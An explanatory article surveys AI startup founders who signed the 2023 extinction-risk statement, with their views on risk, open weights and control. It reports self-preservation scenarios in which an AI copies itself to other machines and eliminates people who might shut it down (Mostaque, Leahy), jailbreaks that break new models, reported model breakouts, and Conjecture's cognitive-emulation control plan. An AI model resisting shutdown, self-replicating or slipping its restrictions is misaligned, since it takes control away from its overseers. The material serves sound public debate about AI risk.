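# AI startup founders outside the frontier labs who signed the 2023 extinction-risk statement

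## What did the Statement say, and which startup founders signed it?

The Statement on AI Risk is a one-sentence open letter about extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published it on 30 May 2023. The full text reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Most press coverage focused on three signatories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Their companies are frontier labs, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, meaning models that learn from broad data and can do many different tasks. Founders and chief executives of smaller AI companies also signed it. Their businesses had little in common. Stability AI was best known for an image generator, and Helsing for military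 software.

The Center for AI Safety's staff opened the *Statement on AI Risk* with a short note on its purpose. They wrote that experts and policymakers were already discussing many AI risks, but people still found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe ones. They hoped a short sentence would make that easier and create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously, so that those who worried would know that others did too. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, gave the New York Times much the same account, calling the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had spoken of their fears only in private (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*).

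Hendrycks kept the text short on purpose. He told Roose that a menu of 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message, and he wanted signatures from people who disagreed about which dangers were likely and what to do about them. The price of that breadth is that a signature reveals rather little. The Statement contains no probability, no date, no account of how extinction would come about and no policy. A founder who puts the chance at one in a thousand can sign it as honestly as one who puts it at one in two. (One in a thousand, for a world of eight billion people, is still an expected eight million deaths, which is on the scale of a bad pandemic.)

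### How the list works

According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its staff verified signatories by email confirmation or personal contact. Anyone could also sign through a form on the website, which sent a verification email. These checks guard against forged signatures but don't show how much a signatory had thought about the subject.

Roose reported that more than 350 people had signed by the day of release. Hendrycks's group had first shown the sentence to a few well-known experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who had just left Google, and it then spread to staff at the big labs. The list kept growing after release. A copy from October 2024 includes Bill Gates and the US congressman Ted Lieu, who are both missing from the same part of the list on 31 May 2023. It also includes two co-founders of xAI, a company Elon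 Musk announced in July 2023. One of them, Igor Babuschkin, is eleventh from the top, ahead of people who signed before release, so a name's position doesn't show when the person signed.

The signatories' job titles have also not been updated, so they show only what people did when they signed. In January 2026 the Center for AI Safety still listed Mustafa Suleyman as chief executive of Inflection AI and Emad Mostaque as chief executive of Stability AI, though both men had left those posts in March 2024.

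The Wayback Machine, a public web archive, saved the list of signatories on 31 May 2023, and a mirror of that copy survives. It already includes seven of the eleven main founders in the table below: Suleyman, Mostaque, Peter Sarlin, Connor Leahy, Andrew Critch, Ryota Kanai and Marc Warner. The other four (Kanjun Qiu, Andreas Stuhlmüller, Torsten Reil and Karim Beguir) do not appear, and neither do any of the six founders in the shorter entries. They may still have signed by that date, because the copy breaks off at a "Show More" button, as does the fuller copy from 2024. Qiu probably signed before September 2023, because she signed for Generally Intelligent, which took the name Imbue that month.

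### The founders

"Startup founder" here means a founder or chief executive of an AI company that was not a frontier lab when that person signed. The frontier labs here are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, and Microsoft and Meta are also excluded because they are large developers. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati are excluded because they signed as OpenAI executives and founded their own companies later. Suleyman is included because he joined Microsoft only after signing.

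In the table, alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Narrow AI means systems built for one kind of task, such as reading scans or translating text, and several of these companies sold little else.

| Name | Title on the list | What the company made |
|---|---|---|
| **Main entries** | | |
| Mustafa Suleyman | CEO, Inflection AI | Pi, a conversational chatbot, and the language models behind it |
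| Emad Mostaque | CEO, Stability AI | Image generators; helped create Stable Diffusion, which turns text into pictures |
| Kanjun Qiu | CEO, Generally Intelligent | Research on AI agents that reason and write code |
| Peter Sarlin | CEO/Co-founder and Professor, Silo AI and Aalto University | AI systems to order for companies; later, open language models |
| Connor Leahy | CEO, Conjecture | Alignment research |
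| Andrew Critch | CEO & AI Research Scientist, Encultured AI & UC Berkeley | A planned video game for testing ideas in AI safety |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | CEO, Ought | Elicit, an assistant for finding and summarising research papers |
| Ryota Kanai | CEO, Araya, Inc. | AI for industry; research on brain-machine interfaces |
| Marc Warner | CEO, Faculty | AI and data science projects for governments and companies |
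| Torsten Reil | Co-CEO, Helsing | AI software for armed forces; later, drones |
| Karim Beguir | Co-Founder and CEO, InstaDeep | AI for planning problems such as logistics, and for biology |
| **Shorter entries** | | |
| Jack Kokko | CEO and Founder, AlphaSense | Search engine for company filings and market research |
| Anant Bhardwaj | Founder and CEO, Instabase | Software that extracts data from business documents |
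| Younghyun Chung | CEO, Corca | Advertising and recommendation software for online shops |
| Jonathan Cefalu | Chairman and Chief Product Officer, Preamble | Software that limits what a company's language models may do |
| Peter Griggs | Co-Founder, DeepAI | Website offering image and text generators |
| Michael Andregg | Founder, Fathom Radiant | Optical hardware for AI computing |

The Center sorted its signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". Six of the main eleven are in the first group: Qiu, Sarlin, Critch, Stuhlmüller, Kanai and Beguir. Everyone in the shorter entries is in the second. Conjecture is the only company in the table with three senior people on the list by 31 May: Leahy, chief operating officer Chris Scammell, and head of strategy Andrea Miotti.

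Some of these entries only loosely fit the rule. Ought was a nonprofit, although its product became a separate company in 2023, and Fathom Radiant made AI hardware rather than models. Two more signatories, Sanjiv Rai of Genic AI and Andre Fernando De Almeida of Dom Rock, would qualify based on their titles.

Some other signatories fall just outside this group. Adam D'Angelo signed as chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site, and as a member of OpenAI's board, which ties him to a frontier lab. Simon Last co-founded Notion, which mainly makes software for notes and documents. Brian Tse runs Concordia AI, an organisation in Beijing that works on AI safety and governance and does not sell AI systems. Two others signed as employees and have since co-founded AI companies. Vincent Weisser, then at the biotechnology funding company Molecule, co-founded Prime Intellect, which trains open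 models. Stanislav Fort, then head of language models at Stability AI, co-founded AISLE, which looks for security flaws in software.

### A priority, a halt and a prohibition

Comparing the Statement with two other open letters helps show how much founders committed to by signing it. Both letters came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies.

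In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which became known as the pause letter. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked for the halt to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose one if the labs did not act quickly. During the six months, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit how labs followed them. The letter also asked governments for measures including new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks for synthetic media, and liability for harm. It explicitly did not ask for a pause on AI development in general.

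The word "extinction" does not appear in the pause letter. Its signatories wrote about propaganda, lost jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and loss of control over civilisation, so the letter is not simply a stronger version of the Statement. Someone could want a halt because of disinformation and think extinction far-fetched. Among the heads of the labs, it was common to take the risk of extinction seriously but not want a halt. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, pointed out that Altman had complained that the pause letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed, and then signed the 22-word Statement, which did not call for a pause.

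The Future of Life Institute went further in October 2025 with the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*, describes such AI as still hypothetical. The signatories would lift the ban only with strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably. The institute has counted 134,015 signatures, compared with 31,810 for the pause letter.

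The 2025 prohibition on superintelligence has no end date, which makes it much stricter in duration than the six-month pause, but its reach may be narrower. The pause letter set its limit at an existing model, GPT-4, so any lab could tell whether it was about to exceed it. Superintelligence has no such marker, and a company could accept the prohibition while training models far stronger than GPT-4.

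Mostaque is the only main founder known to have signed the Statement, the pause letter and the 2025 call for a prohibition. Fortune (2023) named him and Leahy among the signatories of the pause letter, and the Future of Life Institute's newsletter named Mostaque among the company executives who backed the prohibition. The newsletter names only a handful of the tens of thousands of signatories, so it doesn't show whether the other ten founders signed.

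Career Settler's blog post *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023) reproduces an early version of the pause letter's signatures. Roughly the first 800 names include Andregg and Cefalu, from the shorter entries, and colleagues of two other founders: Nick Hay, who co-founded Encultured AI with Critch, and Kevin Baragona, the chief executive of DeepAI. None of the other nine main founders is among those names. For most of them, this is almost no evidence that they didn't sign, since 800 is under 3 per cent of the final total. For Suleyman, it is weak evidence that he had not signed by then, because he was a co-founder of DeepMind and the institute listed its most prominent supporters first.

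The six-month halt proposed in the pause letter would hardly have affected AlphaSense and Instabase, which were not about to train a successor to GPT-4. Inflection, however, was building language models to compete with OpenAI's, so signing the letter would have been a much larger concession for Suleyman than for Kokko or Bhardwaj. Signing the Statement required no concession from any of them.

Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 staff at the frontier labs, including Dario Amodei, had produced their own text in July 2026, asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. This request is more concrete than the Statement's call to make reducing extinction risk a priority, but well short of a call for a halt.

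### Did the signatories have something to gain?

Many critics suspected that the Statement served the companies whose leaders had signed it. Brian Merchant, a technology columnist, had argued in March 2023 that doomsaying works as marketing for someone in Altman's position, because a product that might end the world must be very capable. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) took up this argument again on the day the Statement was released. Meyer thought the Statement's vagueness appealed to the signatories because they could advertise the power of the technology without agreeing to anything that would limit them.

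The other version of the suspicion is that AI executives wanted regulation that would favour their own companies. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz said the Center's funding was opaque and wondered whether the campaign was linked to the executives' calls for more rules. The Los Angeles Times compared this to Facebook, which asked for regulation and was then included when legislators wrote it. In other industries, large companies have warned of a danger, legislators have turned to them for expertise, and the resulting rules have matched what those companies already did while newcomers struggled to comply. The suspicion had some basis. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had met President Biden that same month, according to Roose, and Altman supported a government licence for makers of the largest models.

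The Next Web's *AI poses ‘risk of extinction,’ warn European tech luminaries* (2023) made a different complaint, noting that many of those giving the warning were also resisting rules that could hurt their businesses. This is hard to reconcile with the charge that they were seeking regulation, unless the companies wanted rules that would apply mainly to others. A company with enough influence to shape a law could get such rules.

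It is much less plausible for most of the people in the table, because compliance has fixed costs that weigh more heavily on small companies. If an audit cost $1 million, that would be 0.01 per cent of annual revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales, but 10 per cent for one with $10 million. If legislators had responded to the Statement with broad rules for every AI company, the rules would have burdened Corca or Araya far more than OpenAI, and neither had an obvious way to influence the drafting. Altman had in mind a licence for only the largest models, which would have exempted nearly all of the seventeen. Inflection and perhaps Stability AI were the most likely to need one. Even then, the smaller companies might have been hurt indirectly, because many startups rent their models from larger developers, and a licensing scheme could leave them with fewer sellers.

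Founders of companies that sell safety are the exception, because they did have a commercial reason to sign. The Decoder described Conjecture as a company dedicated to applied and scalable alignment research, and Preamble sells a product meant to keep other companies' models within limits. If governments demanded safer AI, both companies could expect more customers, as could Faculty, which advises governments. This commercial reason doesn't tell us much about whether the founders were sincere, since people who sincerely fear AI are also more likely than others to start companies that try to make it safe. A founder's statements from before there was anything to sell are better evidence of sincerity than the signature.

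The accusation that signatories wanted publicity is harder to dismiss for small companies. A founder could get a company's name onto the same page as Hinton's and Altman's with a web form and one email, and a little-known startup benefits more from that than OpenAI does. Still, fear of extinction seems unlikely to help sell document search. The founders' motives also don't discredit the statement, especially since hundreds of the other signatories are academics with no AI product to promote.

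### Founders who disagreed

Mansoor Ahmed-Rengers, the chief executive of OpenOrigins, publicly objected. His company makes tools for proving that photos and videos are authentic. In a notice on its website, OpenOrigins reported his view that the focus on extinction diverts attention from more tangible harm by AI companies, such as invading privacy and spreading disinformation. He wanted stricter regulation, disclosure when content comes from an AI product, and tools to detect harmful uses.

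Plenty of people outside the startup world agreed with Ahmed-Rengers. The computational linguist Emily Bender, whom Meyer quotes, wanted attention on the real harms corporations were doing in the name of AI. The critics in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* listed algorithmic harm, exploited labour, stolen data and AI's energy use. Hendrycks answered in the Center for AI Safety's press release that governments and industry should grapple with immediate risks such as misinformation and also confront the threat from future systems. The two sides disagree mostly about whether worry about extinction crowds out worry about present harms such as disinformation. If it does, Ahmed-Rengers has a point even if the long-term danger is real, but if legislators can deal with both, he has given no reason against signing. His remedies are close to part of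 the pause letter, whose signatories asked for watermarks and ways to trace where content came from.

Ahmed-Rengers's argument is open to the same suspicion as the Statement. A company that authenticates images gains when people worry about fakes, just as Leahy's company, Conjecture, gains when they worry about alignment. These interests don't show that either man is wrong.

Two better-known founders are also missing from the visible part of the list: Aidan Gomez of Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts models that anyone can download. CIO Dive noted when the Statement was released that nobody from Hugging Face had signed. This doesn't show that either man disagreed with the Statement, since their names could be further down the list, or nobody may have asked them to sign.

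## What have the founders who trained general-purpose models said about the risk?

Stability AI, Inflection AI, Generally Intelligent and Silo AI all trained general-purpose models, so they were closer to the frontier labs than most of the companies in the table. Their founders disagree about what the danger is. Mostaque thinks there is an even chance that AI will kill everyone. Suleyman has mostly written about losing control of powerful technologies, and Qiu worries that a few companies will gain power over everyone else. Sarlin seems to have said almost nothing about the risk.

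### Emad Mostaque and Stability AI

Mostaque was a hedge fund manager before he founded Stability AI. In April 2026 he told the interviewer Liron Shapira, in *Emad Mostaque Has A 50% P(Doom) & A Plan To Lower It*, that the company grew out of a project that used AI to organise COVID-19 research. Several AI labs had promised to let the project use their technology, but almost none did, for safety or commercial reasons. He concluded that the world needed open equivalents.

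Stability's best-known model, Stable Diffusion, came out in August 2022 with open weights, so anyone could download the trained model's parameters, run it and change it. The company later released open models for language, audio, video and 3D objects. Mostaque says people have downloaded its models about 300 million times. Giving away an image generator is compatible with his fear of extinction, because he fears systems that can make plans or copy themselves to other computers, and an image generator can't do either.

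Mostaque has put the chance of human extinction from AI at 50 per cent since at least 2024. In 2024 he wrote that, over an undefined period, the chance of highly capable AI systems "wiping us all out is a coin toss". The quotation appears in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. People in AI call such an estimate p(doom), short for the probability of doom. As Axios noted in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), there is no scientific way to calculate it, and some people count the collapse of civilisation as doom while others count only extinction.

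The length of that period matters a great deal, because a risk of 1 per cent a year would take 69 years to reach 50 per cent, whereas a 50 per cent chance within five years means about 13 per cent a year. Mostaque probably means something closer to the second, since he told Shapira that takeoff, when AI starts to improve very quickly, would come within the next few years. But in Into the Impossible's *Roman Yampolskiy vs Emad Mostaque*, a podcast debate from the summer of 2026, he described p(doom) as shorthand for how worried he is and a way to start a conversation, so he doesn't treat the number as a measurement.

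Mostaque's main scenario begins with a capable AI built for an ordinary purpose. It develops a tendency to keep itself running and copies itself to other machines. It then gets rid of people, because they might shut it down or build a rival. Mostaque doesn't think the AI would need to be far more intelligent than any human. He thinks a very competent and persuasive system could get people to do whatever it couldn't do itself. He also has a shorter version, "a billion robots and a bad firmware upgrade".

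As evidence, Mostaque cites safety reports from labs such as Anthropic, which he reads as showing that more capable models behave more evasively. He also cites jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator breaks new models within hours, and Mostaque told Shapira he might lower his estimate if a model came out that Pliny couldn't break. Jailbreaks are only loosely related to his main scenario, since they show that a user can misdirect a model, while in his scenario the model goes wrong without anyone's help. Mostaque connects the two by saying that training hides a model's unwanted personalities without removing them.

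A general criticism of p(doom) on Yudkowsky and Soares's website is that one number doesn't show whether someone thinks people can't prevent a catastrophe or thinks they could but won't. Mostaque partly addressed this when Shapira asked him what would happen if everyone backed his plan. He said his figure would fall, but he struggled to see it going below 30 or 40 per cent. By his estimate, the plan would therefore remove at most two-fifths of the risk.

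Mostaque signed the pause letter in March 2023 because he wanted a six-month break and saw no public discussion. He remembers being the only AI chief executive to sign apart from Elon Musk, but Leahy and Kevin Baragona of DeepAI signed too. By 2026 he thought a pause had become impractical because states were racing each other and small models had become so good that limits on computing power would miss dangerous ones. He told Shapira that a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba matched the best models of the previous summer. He would still like a pause if it could work. When the host of the summer debate asked him to choose between permanently halting all frontier training and publishing the weights of every frontier model, he chose the halt, which is closer to what Leahy has called for.

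Emad Mostaque left Stability in March 2024. He says he left because image generation was becoming a commodity and because a few companies with the wrong incentives were going to build the AI for schools, hospitals and courts. He was also under pressure to go. Bloomberg had reported in November 2023 that Coatue, one of Stability's investors, wanted him to resign. Prem Akkaraju became Stability's chief executive in June 2024 and moved the company further towards tools for film, music and advertising.

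Mostaque now runs Intelligent Internet, which builds open-source AI for public services. He wants each state or country to have a "state champion", a kind of citizen-owned utility that gives every citizen a free AI agent. The company is also building a system to advise governments on policy. In April 2026 he expected a few dozen institutions to have it by June and everyone else by September. He hopes that better-informed governments will respond sooner, and that a large network of public AI systems would be hard for a rogue AI to overpower. Shapira objected that an AI much more capable than people might find a way around the network. Mostaque replied that there probably wasn't much anyone could do about that now.

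Mostaque's book *The Last Economy* is about the case in which people survive. He expects companies to be able to copy any employee who works at a screen for perhaps $10 a month, so that human thinking loses nearly all its market value. He proposes a new currency that state champions would earn by running AI for the public, much as Bitcoin miners earn coins for computation. The Cognitive Revolution's *The Machines Are Taking Our Jobs*, an interview about the book, gave readers 1,000 days to prepare. In April 2026, Into the Impossible's *AI Insider CEO* put the time left at roughly 800 days, which would run out in June 2028.

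### Do open weights make extinction more likely?

Mostaque supports open weights mainly because he thinks every person, court and government will come to rely on AI, and that nobody is trustworthy enough to control it for everyone else. If the systems are open, people can check how they work and whose interests they serve. Fortune (2025) reported similar arguments from others that open models widen access, speed up innovation and let more outsiders look for faults. Mostaque also thinks defenders need open models. In the summer of 2026 he said that Hugging Face had used GLM, an open Chinese model, to defend itself against an OpenAI model, because the frontier labs restrict what their models can do in cybersecurity.

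The main objection to publishing a model's weights is that nobody can recall them. If the developer of a closed model learns that it helps people make biological weapons, the developer can change it or switch it off for everyone. Once people have copied an open model, a fix reaches only those who choose to install it. Users can also retrain an open model to remove its safeguards. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta had published many of its models, acknowledged in 2024 that a significant change in capabilities might make it unsafe to keep doing so.

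Stable Diffusion's history illustrates both arguments. Its developers trained it on images from LAION-5B, a list of links. Because the list was public, Stanford researchers could examine it, and in December 2023 they reported that it linked to more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse. The list's owners withdrew it, but models already trained on it stayed on people's computers.

Roman Yampolskiy, the computer scientist who debated Mostaque and another signatory of the Statement, accepts that public inspection improves ordinary software such as printer drivers. He thinks an independent agent that nobody understands or controls is different, and that sharing it widely makes everyone less safe. Mostaque agreed but added that "it's coming anyway".

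That is a fair reply from a company whose rivals are about to publish something equally capable, since one more release adds little danger. It doesn't work for whoever publishes the most capable open model, because that release gives everyone something new. Delaying it by even a year could be worthwhile if defenders used the time to fix security holes. Mostaque also told Shapira that security at the labs is terrible and that people should assume China, Russia and North Korea already have the weights of closed models. Even so, a model that three governments have is a smaller problem than one that anybody can download.

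How open weights affect the risk of extinction depends on how extinction would happen. If the greatest danger is a small group using AI to seize power, open weights could help others resist, though people would probably survive a seizure of power. If the greatest danger is an AI that spreads and escapes control, giving strangers copies increases it. Mostaque's main scenario is the second, so his fears fit poorly with his case for open weights. They fit better with the narrow tools he told Yampolskiy he was building, which would do the work of competent civil servants, doctors and lawyers. Yampolskiy did not object to those tools.

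### Mustafa Suleyman, from Inflection to Microsoft

Suleyman co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and Inflection AI in 2022. Inflection released Pi, a friendly assistant for everyday conversation and advice, in May 2023, the same month as the Statement. It raised $1.3 billion in June, and in July it joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon in making voluntary safety commitments at the White House, including a commitment to have outside experts test new systems before release.

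Suleyman set out his view of the danger in *The Coming Wave*, which he wrote with Michael Bhaskar and published in September 2023. The book is about containment, which he defines as the ability to monitor, limit, control and if necessary shut down a technology. He argues that useful technologies have nearly always spread despite efforts to stop them. Nuclear weapons are a partial exception because they are so expensive and difficult to make. AI and synthetic biology are getting cheaper, have many uses and can give a small group enormous power, while national rivalry and profit push developers on. He warns that someone could release an engineered pandemic if governments fail to contain these technologies, but that governments may end up watching everyone if they try too hard. He concludes that containment looks impossible and that people must make it possible anyway.

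His remedies include far more technical safety research, independent audits, international treaties, and using the small number of advanced chip makers to slow AI development. Publishing a powerful model's weights would make this kind of containment much harder, because the developer could no longer limit the model or shut it down.

In Suleyman's account, catastrophe comes more from people misusing technology than from AI turning against them. That may explain why, in a September 2023 interview with MIT Technology Review, less than four months after the Statement, he called the discussion of existential risk a "completely bonkers distraction" from practical problems such as privacy and bias. The remark is hard to reconcile with the Statement's call to make reducing extinction risk a global priority. Perhaps he objected to speculation about superintelligence and still took engineered pandemics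 seriously, but the Statement is specifically about extinction from AI.

In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, his co-founder Karén Simonyan and most of Inflection's staff. It also paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Inflection then turned to business customers under a new chief executive, Sean White. Suleyman has led Microsoft's AI division since then, so he now speaks for a large developer with its own models to sell.

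Until 2025, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI barred it from doing its own AGI research and limited the size of the models it could train, Fortune (2025) reported. A new deal lifted those restrictions. In November 2025 Suleyman announced a superintelligence team that he would lead, and Simonyan was among those joining its work. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) described this as an attempt to catch up in the race towards AGI.

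In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Suleyman defined superintelligence in the usual broad sense, but his proposal is more modest. In a Project Syndicate article that same month, *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he wrote that developers should focus on "domain-specific superintelligence" with practical benefits for billions of people, and should not build a system that can endlessly improve itself. The superintelligence he proposes would have to remain subordinate to humanity forever. A system that excels only at medicine would not meet his own definition of superintelligence. It would be a very strong narrow AI, which is close to what Yampolskiy recommends. However, Suleyman also told Axios that Microsoft would build frontier models, which are usually general.

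Suleyman has also promised restraint. According to Particle News' *Mustafa Suleyman Sets ‘Humanist Superintelligence’ Red Lines*, a summary of a Bloomberg interview, he said Microsoft would withhold superintelligence until the company had proved it could control it, and he called for independent audits and government involvement. His promise is weaker than the prohibition that the Future of Life Institute's signatories demanded in October 2025, because they want developers to stop before building superintelligence, whereas his promise seems to apply once Microsoft has built it. A system can cause harm before release, and Mostaque noted in the summer of 2026 that OpenAI models had recently broken out. The audits matter because the value of Suleyman's promise also depends on who decides whether Microsoft has proved control.

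Suleyman's most recent argument is about the welfare of AI models. He doesn't believe that they are conscious or can suffer, and he has called protecting their welfare "very dangerous" (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake*, December 2026). He argues that telling models in training that their welfare matters will make them very hard to control. Presumably he worries that such a model would have a reason to resist being shut down or retrained. That is much like the start of Mostaque's main scenario, so the argument deserves to be taken seriously even from someone who doubts that AI can suffer. But it is about what developers teach their models, and a company could forbid its customers to be cruel to a model without teaching the model that its welfare matters.

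In the debate with Yampolskiy, Mostaque said people owe AI systems some moral consideration, as they do other species, but should never grant them personhood, because the systems will become more capable than humans.

### Kanjun Qiu and Imbue

Qiu co-founded Generally Intelligent, now Imbue, with Josh Albrecht in 2021. According to YesPress' *Imbue wants you in the driver's seat*, the company raised $200 million at a valuation of more than $1 billion and trained reasoning models with over 100 billion parameters on about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That was a serious attempt at general-purpose AI for a company with about 20 staff, by YesPress' count.

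Imbue originally wanted to build agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer for their users. In *Empowering humans in the age of AI*, Qiu (2025) explained why she changed course. She had assumed that agents would spread power, but she came to think that the company behind an agent would hold much of that power, because it controls how the agent makes decisions about its user's life. The company might steer people towards sponsored products, sell data they had shared in confidence, or play on their emotions to keep them using the agent. Recommendation algorithms on social media already do some of this. Qiu sees the way AI shifts power as its core problem, and she fears a future in which most people "quietly become less free".

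Qiu's remedy is for people to make and control their own software. Imbue therefore moved from training its own models towards tools for programmers. In September 2025 it relaunched Sculptor, which lets a user run several coding agents at once, each in a separate container. Qiu also wants new laws that would let people take their own data out of companies' systems, so that their personal agents could compete with corporate ones. Other laws she wants would protect people from agents that try to addict them, distort their beliefs or secretly influence what they buy.

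Qiu's essay, which she first published in May 2025 and updated in April 2026, doesn't mention extinction. She may still agree with the Statement, since someone can fear both extinction and a slow loss of freedom. People who depend on AI that they can't inspect or change may also find it harder to respond when something goes badly wrong. But the laws she proposes would do little about an AI that its own developer couldn't control.

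Her approach is also limited in practice because Sculptor, when it relaunched, ran copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Its users therefore controlled the software they made but not the model that wrote it. Open weights would give them more control, but would also carry the risks that Yampolskiy describes. In *A Healthy Ecosystem for AI Agents*, Boulos (2025), who works on policy and safety at Imbue, wrote that the company was supporting business models for open software and basic research on neural networks to give users this control.

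Qiu remains chief executive. As of 2026, Imbue's products also include Bouncer, which filters a user's feed on the social network X, and Cloud in a Bottle, which helps people run software on their own servers. The company has a waiting list for Studio, which it describes as a way to reimagine the personal computer.

### Peter Sarlin and Silo AI

Sarlin co-founded Silo AI in Helsinki in 2017. The company mostly built AI systems for large companies, including Philips, Rolls-Royce, Unilever and Allianz, and began releasing open language models after he signed the Statement. Two of them are Poro, which handles Finnish and English, and Viking, which covers the Nordic languages and English. Developers train most large models mainly on English text, so the models often work less well in smaller languages.

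Sarlin's reasons for openness are different from Mostaque's. According to *Peter Sarlin*, a biography page from the Finnish public innovation fund Sitra, he wanted to ensure Europe's digital sovereignty and give more people access to language models. The objection that nobody can recall published weights also applies to Poro and Viking, but the risk seems much lower because they were modest models whose main advantage was the languages they covered.

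The American chip maker AMD agreed to buy Silo AI for $665 million in 2024, ITPro reported in *AMD’s acquisition spree continues with $665 million deal for Silo AI*. The sale is in tension with European sovereignty, although Silo had already trained its models on AMD's hardware. Sarlin continued to run the unit until early 2026. At the DLD conference in Munich that year, he argued that Europe should build AI in industries where it is already strong rather than just use it.

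He now chairs NestAI, which works on AI for physical machines, and Qutwo, which helps companies prepare for quantum computing. Forum Nordic reported that Qutwo raised €25 million at a valuation of €325 million soon after its launch in February 2026. He has also used some of the money from the AMD sale to fund 13 AI professorships at Finnish universities and in ELLIS, a European research network.

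Sarlin doesn't appear to have publicly explained why he signed the Statement, given a probability of extinction, or called for a pause. His public remarks on AI are mostly about European industry, research and access to technology. He signed as both a professor at Aalto University and a chief executive, so he may have seen himself as one of the many academics on the list.

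## What have the founders of safety and research companies said and done?

Connor Leahy, Andrew Critch and Andreas Stuhlmüller were all working on AI safety well before May 2023, and each founded an organisation meant to make advanced AI less dangerous. They disagree about where the danger comes from. Leahy expects people to lose control of a superintelligent system, while Critch thinks competition among many ordinary systems could displace people. Stuhlmüller worried about training AI to produce results that merely look good. Ryota Kanai came to the subject from neuroscience and did not found his company, Araya, to prevent a catastrophe.

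### Connor Leahy, from open models to Conjecture

Leahy first became known for reproducing OpenAI's work. In 2019, while OpenAI was withholding the full version of its language model GPT-2, he built a setup in his student dormitory to train a similar model. The next year he co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that wanted to replicate GPT-3. The group released two models with open weights: the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J in June 2021 and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX in February 2022.

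According to *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, a collection of paraphrases from his interviews and writing, Leahy defends EleutherAI's model releases because they let safety researchers outside the big labs study large models. He also said EleutherAI would not automatically publish anything it thought too dangerous or ahead of the frontier. GPT-J was far behind GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, but it was the largest open model of its kind at the time, so it gave people something new. Leahy now shares the usual worries about open weights.

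Leahy founded Conjecture in London in March 2022 with Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour, partly because volunteers could not sustain difficult safety research. It was a for-profit company, and the EA Forum lists the Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy among its investors.

Leahy argues that AI could cause a catastrophe without malice or consciousness. In his account, a system can understand what people want without caring about it. If it is pursuing a goal, it has a reason to avoid being switched off, much as in Mostaque's main scenario. Once such a system is better than people at business, politics, science and manipulation, he thinks no government could reliably regain control. Critics are most likely to question the step about pursuing a goal, because a system that answers questions need not pursue anything so single-mindedly. Leahy replies that critics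 should explain why progress would stop or stay safe. That is a fair demand of a company building such a system, but it doesn't show how likely the catastrophe is.

Leahy also doubts that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of making chatbots behave, will work. In this method, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the highly rated kind more common. He told Time magazine in February 2023 that this puts "a nice little mask" on a system that remains alien underneath. The raters can only judge the answers they see, so an unusual prompt may bring out behaviour that nobody has rated. Feedback may still be useful, because a model can learn a general habit from a limited number of examples, but how much it helps depends on how far the habit extends.

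### Cognitive emulation

Conjecture tried several research directions before settling on one. In *2 Years*, Leahy (2024) admitted that most of them had not worked. Leahy, Black and colleagues had reviewed the company's first eight months in *Conjecture* (2022), and Ben Pace praised them in a comment for separating finished work they liked from actual progress on alignment. Refine, the company's incubator for new alignment researchers, also seems to have missed its goals, according to the outside review *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*.

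In February 2023, Conjecture announced that it would pursue cognitive emulation, a plan for controlling AI systems. Leahy distinguished control from alignment, which he defines as building an AI that wants what its users want. He thought nobody had a solution to alignment. Control, the easier problem, means that people know what the system can and can't do and that it does exactly what they tell it to.

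Under the plan set out in Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation*, an AI that played chess well would do so by thinking about the game much as a strong human player does. The company did not want to simulate a brain's neurons. It wanted to copy the steps of a person's reasoning, whatever machinery carried them out, in roughly this order:

1. Break a task into small steps of the kind a person would take. To check an invoice, for instance, a clerk reads the price on the invoice, reads the price on the order and compares them.
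2. Build a separate component for each step. Ordinary code can compare two prices, while a language model trained for that one job might read them from a scanned page.
3. Keep a record of which components nobody fully understands. Conjecture called these parts "Magic" and wanted as few of them as possible.
4. Join the components together, so that a person can follow how the system reached its result and find the step that failed.
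5. Keep the whole system within roughly human abilities, so that laws and workplace checks designed for people still apply to it.

Conjecture's proposed test for the last step is that a developer should be able to take any safety scheme that relies on people and replace the people with these systems without much changing how the scheme works.

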